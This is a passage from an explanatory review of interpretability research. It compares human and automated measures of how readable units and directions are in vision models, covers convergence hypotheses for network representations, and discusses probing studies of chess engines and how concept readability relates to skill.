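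The study also compared the same architectures with different training sets. Training on 400 million images instead of 1 million made little difference to the average score, but it changed where the readable units were. In both CLIP models, later layers scored clearly better than earlier ones, but this pattern was much weaker in the versions trained on the smaller set.

The 80% applies only to pictures at the extremes of a unit's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for a ResNet-50 and its CLIP version by choosing the new pictures from around the 99th percentile. These pictures still activate the unit strongly, since only about 13,000 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures activate it more, but scores fell sharply. They fell almost to chance when the reference pictures were synthetic images designed to activate the unit. Scores dropped further at the 95th and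 85th percentiles, and the units that were easiest at first did not always remain easy. People had evidently learned what produces a unit's most extreme responses, but much less about the rest of its behaviour.

### An automatic score for 835 models

Testing people is expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced them with a program that compares pictures by visual similarity. Let *E*<sup>+</sup> and *E*<sup>−</sup> be the sets of strongly and weakly activating reference pictures, and *q*<sup>+</sup> and *q*<sup>−</sup> the new pictures of each kind. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

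p = σ(α[(s(q<sup>+</sup>, E<sup>+</sup>) − s(q<sup>+</sup>, E<sup>−</sup>)) − (s(q<sup>−</sup>, E<sup>+</sup>) − s(q<sup>−</sup>, E<sup>−</sup>))])

Here *s* is the average similarity between a picture and a set, σ is the logistic function and α is a constant fitted to human answers. Suppose *q*<sup>+</sup> has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong set and 0.3 to the weak one, while *q*<sup>−</sup> has similarities of 0.2 and 0.4. The bracket is then (0.6 − 0.3) − (0.2 − 0.4) = 0.5, which is positive, so the probability is above 50%. A unit's score is the average over 20 such tasks.

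The automatic scores correlated with the human scores at 0.98 for whole models and 0.80 for single units. Noise in the human answers limits the single-unit correlation to about 0.82. The program also predicted which untested units people would find easiest and hardest, and a new experiment with 236 participants confirmed its predictions.

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest, and more accurate models tended to score lower. The best units were about equally readable in every model, so the averages differed mainly because some models had more unreadable units. Within a network, wider layers tended to score higher, which fits the idea that extra units reduce the need for superposition. But width also tends to vary with depth, and later layers scored higher than most earlier ones.

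They also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training data. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 during the first pass and then declined, while its accuracy kept improving. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

### Why the two measures disagree

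GoogLeNet came fourth of five when Zhou and colleagues counted concepts, but first of 835 on the automatic score. Both results can be right because the concept count is a total for a layer, while the automatic score is an average over units. In the two invented layers below, people score 95% on units that match a concept and 70% on all others.

| | Narrow layer | Wide layer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 250 | 2,000 |
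| Units that match a concept | 100 (40%) | 600 (30%) |
| Distinct concepts matched | 60 | 300 |
| Average two-choice score | 80% | 77.5% |

The average is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80 for the narrow layer and 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 70 = 77.5 for the wide one. The wide layer has five times as many concepts, but its units are slightly harder to understand on average. Testing 84 units from each layer would not reveal the extra concepts, because a sample of fixed size estimates the average, not the total.

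The measures can also diverge when width stays the same. Broden has only 11 colours, so a layer of 256 perfect colour detectors would match at most 11 concepts, yet people could score nearly 100% on it. If training replaces some of these detectors with units for objects, the number of matched concepts rises, while people's average score may fall. This may be part of what happened in the ResNet-50, but nobody counted its concepts during training.

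The better measure depends on the purpose. A layer that contains many concepts helps someone looking for a particular one, even if it also has thousands of obscure units. But explaining everything the layer does requires explaining those units too.

### Testing directions in place of units

Both measures give a lower score to a network that represents its concepts as directions spread over several units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether this affects comparisons between networks. They chose 80 units each from ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and collected the 300 pictures that activated each unit most. From these pictures, they found ten directions in the unit's layer using non-negative matrix factorisation, the method McGrath and colleagues applied to AlphaZero. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest in those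 pictures. In three experiments, 481 people did a version of the two-choice task for either the units or the directions.

The directions were consistently easier to understand, especially in deeper layers. ResNet-50 turned out to be more interpretable than VGG-16, but only when people judged directions. Its directions also depended less on single units. The researchers measured this with an index that applies to any list *d* of *p* non-negative numbers:

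H = (√p − ‖d‖<sub>1</sub>/‖d‖<sub>2</sub>) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖*d*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the numbers and ‖*d*‖<sub>2</sub> is the length of the vector. For four units, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 because it uses a single unit, (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0, and (3, 4, 0, 0) scores (2 − 7/5)/(2 − 1) = 0.6. Testing single units therefore disadvantaged ResNet-50 more than VGG-16. The same difference may explain why VGG had the most concepts per unit in Network Dissection.

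The comparison somewhat favours directions over units, because each direction was the most common of ten while the units were chosen largely at random. Directions had this advantage in both networks, so it doesn't easily explain why the networks' order changed.

Sparse autoencoders give more mixed results. In their automated study, Zimmermann and colleagues found little benefit in a GoogLeNet layer whose units already had an average score of 0.91. In a ResNet-50 layer that averaged 0.85, an autoencoder with ten times as many features as units raised the score to as much as 0.92. Directions seem to help most where single units are hard to interpret. Measuring directions instead of units could therefore remove much of GoogLeNet's lead, but two layers are too few to be sure.

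### Newer vision transformers

People can also sometimes solve the two-choice task by elimination, which weakens it as a test. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference pictures with ones from the middle of a unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. Guessing would give 50%, but people scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT. The ResNet-50 beat the ViT by 83% to 80% in the 2023 study, but after subtracting these baselines, the ViT leads by about 26 points to 23.

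To avoid this problem, the researchers showed people where a feature was active in nine pictures, then asked them either to click where it would be active in a new picture or to describe it in words. They tested directions from sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers. Two were trained with category labels, two on pictures alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3) and two on captioned pictures (CLIP and SigLIP).

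A click's score depends on how the activation there ranks among all points in the picture. An activation equal to the picture's average scores 0.5, the lowest scores 0 and the highest scores 1. If the average lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 15/30 = 0.75. The table gives these scores out of 100. "Plausibility" is the similarity between a description and the feature's top pictures (chance level is 0.19). "Agreement" is the similarity between different people's descriptions.

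| Model | Learned from | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

The last four models are the same size as ViT-B, and all of them scored lower on all three measures. The newer models therefore still do worse when directions are used. Training seems to matter more than size here, since the small ViT also did better than most of them. However, the test may favour the models trained on labels, because it uses the features that mattered most for predicting ImageNet's categories.

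The best predictor of a model's scores was how concentrated its features' activations were. Colin and colleagues measured this by applying the index *H* to the activation map of each picture, so that a feature active at a single point scores 1. Across the six models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click score. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on clicks. Models with more concentrated features also did better on descriptions, so the link isn't just a result of such features giving people an obvious place to click. The evidence covers only six models, though, and in 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how localised a unit's activations were and how well people understood it.

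### A bishop's line in two architectures

In chess, architecture also affects how early in its layers a network can represent a concept, because many concepts involve distant squares. Each of AlphaZero's convolutions carries information only one square in any direction. A bishop on a1 attacks h8 if the six squares between them are empty. Information about the bishop takes seven convolutions to reach h8, or about four blocks, since each block has two convolutions.

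The first-block factor for diagonal moves extended only three squares, the combined reach of the initial convolution and the block's own two convolutions. Probe scores for many concepts kept rising until about block 10, which the short reach of a convolution explains only if those concepts require information to cross the board more than once.

In a transformer such as BT4, attention lets any square receive information from any other in a single layer. The token for h8 can collect information from a1 and the six squares between them at once, and the rest of the layer can compute whether the diagonal is open. A probe could then find the whole diagonal after one layer, whereas a convolutional network has to build up shorter segments of it first.

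Attention also makes such a concept easier to test. Jenner and colleagues could block the connection between two squares in Leela's transformer because a specific attention head carried the information. In AlphaZero, the same information would pass through every square in between and mix with whatever else those squares represent.

The chess studies don't show which architecture matches human concepts better overall, because AlphaZero and BT4 also differ in training and playing strength. Researchers also examined AlphaZero mainly with probes and BT4 with learned dictionaries. To compare the architectures fairly, researchers would train both on the same games and fit the same probes to each.

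## Whether stronger models become easier or harder to map

A stronger model can be easier to map in that researchers can find more human concepts in it, but harder in that those concepts explain a smaller share of its computation. Suppose a weak chess program judges positions only by material and king safety. Researchers can read both concepts from it, and together they explain all of its evaluations. A stronger program uses twenty human concepts, which together explain 60% of the variation in its evaluations, and the rest comes from patterns that nobody has named.

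Probes measure only the first quantity, decodability. The second, coverage, is harder to estimate. Two attempts are the regression that predicted the evaluations of Stockfish's neural network from hand-written concepts, and ICON's figure for unexplained variation. Claims that models become more "human-like" or more "alien" as they improve could refer to either quantity.

### Expectations about stronger models

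In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), described how Chris Olah, then head of an interpretability team at OpenAI, expected interpretability to change as models grow stronger. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused versions of them. With more capacity the concepts become crisper. Olah's example was that Inception v1 is more interpretable than AlexNet. At around human-level performance, he expected models to start becoming harder to understand again, because their concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

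Olah confirmed in the comments that this was a fairly accurate account. A reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that taught itself, would lie on the curve. Olah offered only "wild speculation", but thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. On this view, the curve slopes downward because useful but unfamiliar concepts take more and more effort to learn. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles were asked to learn roughly this kind of concept. Hubinger suspected that the slope might flatten if AI systems helped people with the work.

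The evidence for the curve was thin. Reviewing the post in its comments, Daniel Filan objected that image classifiers only appear to have human-like concepts, since nobody had worked out how the networks compute them. Filan added that an understandable concept can still be hard to find. People easily understand one another's concepts, but neuroscientists can't recover most of them from the wiring of a brain. A later study that scored 835 image models also counts against the rising part of the curve, because Inception v1 scored highest and more accurate models tended to score lower. However, the study scored only single units, and the more accurate models may represent concepts as directions across many units instead.

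John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect the match to continue beyond human level. In most physical systems, only a small summary of the details matters to anything far away. The effect of a gas on its surroundings, for example, depends on its temperature and pressure and hardly at all on the position of each molecule. Wentworth proposes that everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different minds and machines will learn approximately the same ones. Even if this is right, human concepts could cover a smaller share of a stronger model's concepts. A superhuman chess player may need many concepts beyond the human ones, for details that weaker players can ignore.

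Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as networks become larger and more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images, text or sound. Concluding that networks also converge on human concepts requires assuming that people's minds approach the same model. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and test it against brain recordings.

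### Convergence between networks

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed closest to it, and the ten other captions that a language model placed closest to its caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. More capable language models scored higher.

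Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Back into Plato's Cave* with far more pictures to choose neighbours from. With 1,024 pictures, one pair of models scored 0.135, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. This means their lists shared between one and two of their ten neighbours on average. With 15 million pictures, the pair's score fell to 0.008, or fewer than one shared neighbour for every ten pictures. Pairs of vision models did not show this fall.

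A larger collection makes the test stricter. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they don't match. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. In the original test, the improvement with stronger language models also levelled off for recent models.

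Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that similarity measures that compare all the distances between inputs give higher scores to larger models even when the models have nothing in common. One cause is width, because sets of vectors with more dimensions overlap more by chance. The other is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 288 pairs to choose from, and comparing it with a 48-layer model gives 576, so the best match tends to score higher with the deeper model.

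To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of inputs many times, so that a picture no longer goes with its own caption, and recompute the best match each time. They choose a threshold τ that few shuffled scores exceed, then rescale the real score *s*. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the formula is:

s<sub>cal</sub> = max(s − τ, 0) / (1 − τ)

Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.32. The raw scores suggest convergence, but the calibrated scores are 0.125 and 0.118. In the real data, calibration largely removed the trend for measures that use all distances, while agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them.

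*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that these two groups of measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. It looks for shared relations across the whole collection by comparing spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the tree links shared by vision and language models connect an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the local test. They also argue that calibrating the best match can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. They regard convergence on overall structure as an open question.

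Agreement between networks on broad categories is mildly encouraging for mapping human concepts, since a concept such as "car" is likely to be present in many networks. But two networks can give every item the same neighbours and still organise the world in a way no person would recognise, a possibility that only a comparison with people can rule out.

### Similarity to people in language models

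*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models with people. The researchers asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects is more similar to a third, using 128 everyday objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. They used each model's answers to build a map that places similar objects close together. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled this map to fit one based on 4.7 million human judgements, and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

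Larger models tended to have more human-like maps. The correlation between parameter count and similarity to humans was 0.45, so size alone accounts for about a fifth of the variation in similarity. When Studdiford and colleagues considered all the models' characteristics together, size had no significant separate effect. Instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, was the strongest predictor of similarity, and the width of a model's layers also predicted it. GPT-5.4 had a less human-like map than some open models that score far lower on standard benchmarks.

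These results come from the models' answers rather than their activations. A model without instruction tuning may represent lions and tigers as similar internally but still answer a questionnaire badly, which could explain part of the advantage of tuned models. Size is also correlated with width, so a regression can't separate their effects with much confidence. The study gives some reason to expect larger models to use familiar categories, but it doesn't show that probes would find more concepts in them.

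How much size helps also depends on the kind of meaning. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) asked 20 people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, to rate 766 Mandarin words on ten scales. Larger models agreed better with people on eight of the scales, including space, time and causality. On the other two, emotion and animacy (how alive something seems), agreement showed no significant trend with size.

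Hong and colleagues also recorded the brain activity of a storyteller and 22 listeners, and used the ratings to predict how the listeners' activity followed the storyteller's. Predictions from human and model ratings differed most for animacy, emotion and socialness. Hong and colleagues suggest that these meanings depend on experience that text only partly conveys. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and their order by size is uncertain because it relies on outside estimates.

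To compare models with brains, researchers give a person and a model the same text, then fit a linear map from the model's activations to the person's brain responses. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 such studies and found that larger models often predict the responses better. But when one of the studies accounted for width by comparing each trained model with an untrained one of the same width, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. A wider layer gives the linear map more numbers to work with, whether or not they are meaningful. Another study found that a model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, matched brain responses almost as well as models trained on billions.

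Some measurements show that meaning becomes more human-like in larger language models, but the trend is modest, uneven and partly explained by the models' greater width. None of these studies estimates what share of a model's activations human concepts cover. A model could reproduce human judgements about lions and banjos perfectly using a small fraction of its activations.

### Early and late layers of a strong chess network

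The claim that networks become less human-like as they get stronger rests heavily on a study of a chess transformer, in which Lomasov and colleagues found human concepts harder to read in late layers than in early ones. They conclude that "as the transformer model becomes more capable at chess, it becomes less human-like". But they compared four layers of one trained network, and a weak network might show the same decline from early to late layers.

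Their second argument uses Chess960, whose shuffled starting positions make memorised openings useless. Lomasov and colleagues state that accuracy dropped by 10–20% when probes trained on standard chess were tested on Chess960. But they tested six concepts with three kinds of probe, and only four of the 18 drops reach ten percentage points. The drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 points and average 7.6. If the claim refers to relative drops, such as the fall from 79.6% to 67.9% for one knight-outpost probe, ten of the 18 reach 10%, but the largest is 15%.

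They also found that probes trained only on Chess960 often did worse than probes transferred from standard chess, and suggested that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret. A simpler explanation is that they had only 40 Chess960 positions per concept, which is very few for a probe with a thousand or more weights.

The network in the study plays standard chess at a rating of about 2750 but Chess960 at close to amateur level, and human concepts were harder to read in the Chess960 positions. This is evidence against the idea that stronger play makes concepts less readable, but it is weak because the positions also differ in other ways.

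### Engines that imitate people

Chess engines trained to copy human players offer a better comparison, because researchers can choose how strong a player the engine should imitate. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, published in 2020, introduced Maia, a set of networks based on AlphaZero's design and trained on human games. They correctly predicted between 46% and 52% of people's moves, depending on the players' level. No version of Stockfish or Leela exceeded 46% at any level. A strong engine therefore predicts human moves poorly, though it may represent the same concepts as people and use them to choose different moves.

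*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced the separate networks with one that takes the player's rating as an input. Probes predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position better when this rating was higher. Probes for simpler facts, such as whether a player has both bishops or can capture the opponent's queen, did equally well at every rating.

This helps explain why Jiao and colleagues found almost no change in the same network. Their 172 concepts are all yes-or-no facts about the board, which players of any strength need. For the average concept, probe accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points across the 11 rating levels, and probes trained at one level worked well at the others.

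The weak settings also had the information needed for good moves. Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. On new positions involving the same concept, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating. A layer trained for one concept usually made play worse on the others, so the gains did not come from a general improvement in play.

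In this network, the same human concepts are readable at every skill level, but how much they influence the move changes. Counting readable concepts would therefore not distinguish a beginner from an expert.

*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* reports that many concepts were easier to read in networks that imitate stronger players. Simple concepts were clearest in early layers, while complex ones emerged in later layers. The choice of concepts may explain the disagreement with Jiao and colleagues, as it does for the results on Maia-2. This increase in readability would fit the rising part of Olah's curve, but networks that imitate human players can't show what happens beyond human level.

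### Skill and depth

If strong play relies more on late layers, and human concepts are harder to read there, coverage could fall with skill even though the concepts remain readable elsewhere. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, tested the first half of this idea on Maia-3, a later engine of the same kind with eight layers. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the network's score for a given move changed. The average depth of the effect is

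centre = Σ ℓm<sub>ℓ</sub> / Σ m<sub>ℓ</sub>

where *m*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the total effect of removing heads in layer ℓ. If the effect is 3 in layer 2 and 1 in layer 6, the centre is (6 + 6)/4 = 3. If it is 2 in each, the centre moves to 4.

The centre moved deeper at every step up in rating for forks, which are moves that attack the king and queen at once. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, it shifted by 0.52 layers for pawn forks and 0.88 for knight forks. The shift was smaller for quiet moves, but it occurred even for blunders. The psychologist Tom Griffiths had suggested to Litman that a more skilled network might instead detect forks earlier, leaving more layers in which to use the information.

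The shift is weak evidence about how human the concepts are. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two later heads became four to eight times as influential for knight forks as the rating rose. At the highest rating, they accounted for 30% of the total effect. One of them connects squares in the pattern of a knight's move, which any chess player would recognise, so the deeper computation used at the skilled setting is at least partly readable.

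Maia-2 and Maia-3 are limited as evidence about strength because each is a single network trained on games by players at all levels. The rating setting changes only how the network uses what it has learned. A network trained without strong players' games might lack concepts that these networks keep even at their lowest setting.

### A test across a series of networks

A direct test would apply the same probes to a series of networks that range from weak to superhuman. In chess, researchers could run it as follows:

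1. Train networks of one architecture by self-play and save copies from beginner level to well beyond the best human players. Repeat this with several widths, so that strength and size don't always rise together.
2. Give every copy the same positions, half from human games and half from games between the strongest copies.
3. Fit the same probes for a long list of concepts in every layer. Count a concept as readable only if its probe beats one trained on the raw input and one trained on a random network.
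4. Estimate coverage by keeping only the part of the activations that lies along the concept directions, and checking how often the network still chooses the same move. Compare this with an equal number of random directions.

The fourth step is what would separate the hypotheses, because they disagree more about coverage than about readability.

| Expectation | From weak to human level | Beyond human level |
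|---|---|---|
| Olah's curve | Readability and coverage rise after an early dip | Coverage falls, even if familiar concepts stay readable |
| Natural abstractions | Both rise | Both stay high |
| Strength makes networks alien | Both fall | Both keep falling |

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero throughout its training and found that many human concepts became readable from its activations as it improved, while a few later became less readable. They mainly followed concepts one at a time, so their results don't show whether these concepts together accounted for a growing or shrinking share of what the network computed.

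The test is harder to interpret past human level, because a falling probe score could mean that the network has become more accurate than the labels. Researchers could check this by searching deeply from the positions where the probe and the label disagree, to see which was closer to the truth. Keeping only some of the activations can also push a network into states it never normally reaches. The random directions would help control for this, since they disturb the network in a similar way without preserving the concepts.

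Even if the coverage score is low, people might still be able to understand the rest. It could include concepts that people have but left off the list, and concepts they would understand if taught. Adding the teachable concepts to the list and repeating the fourth step would show how much of the gap people can close by learning.
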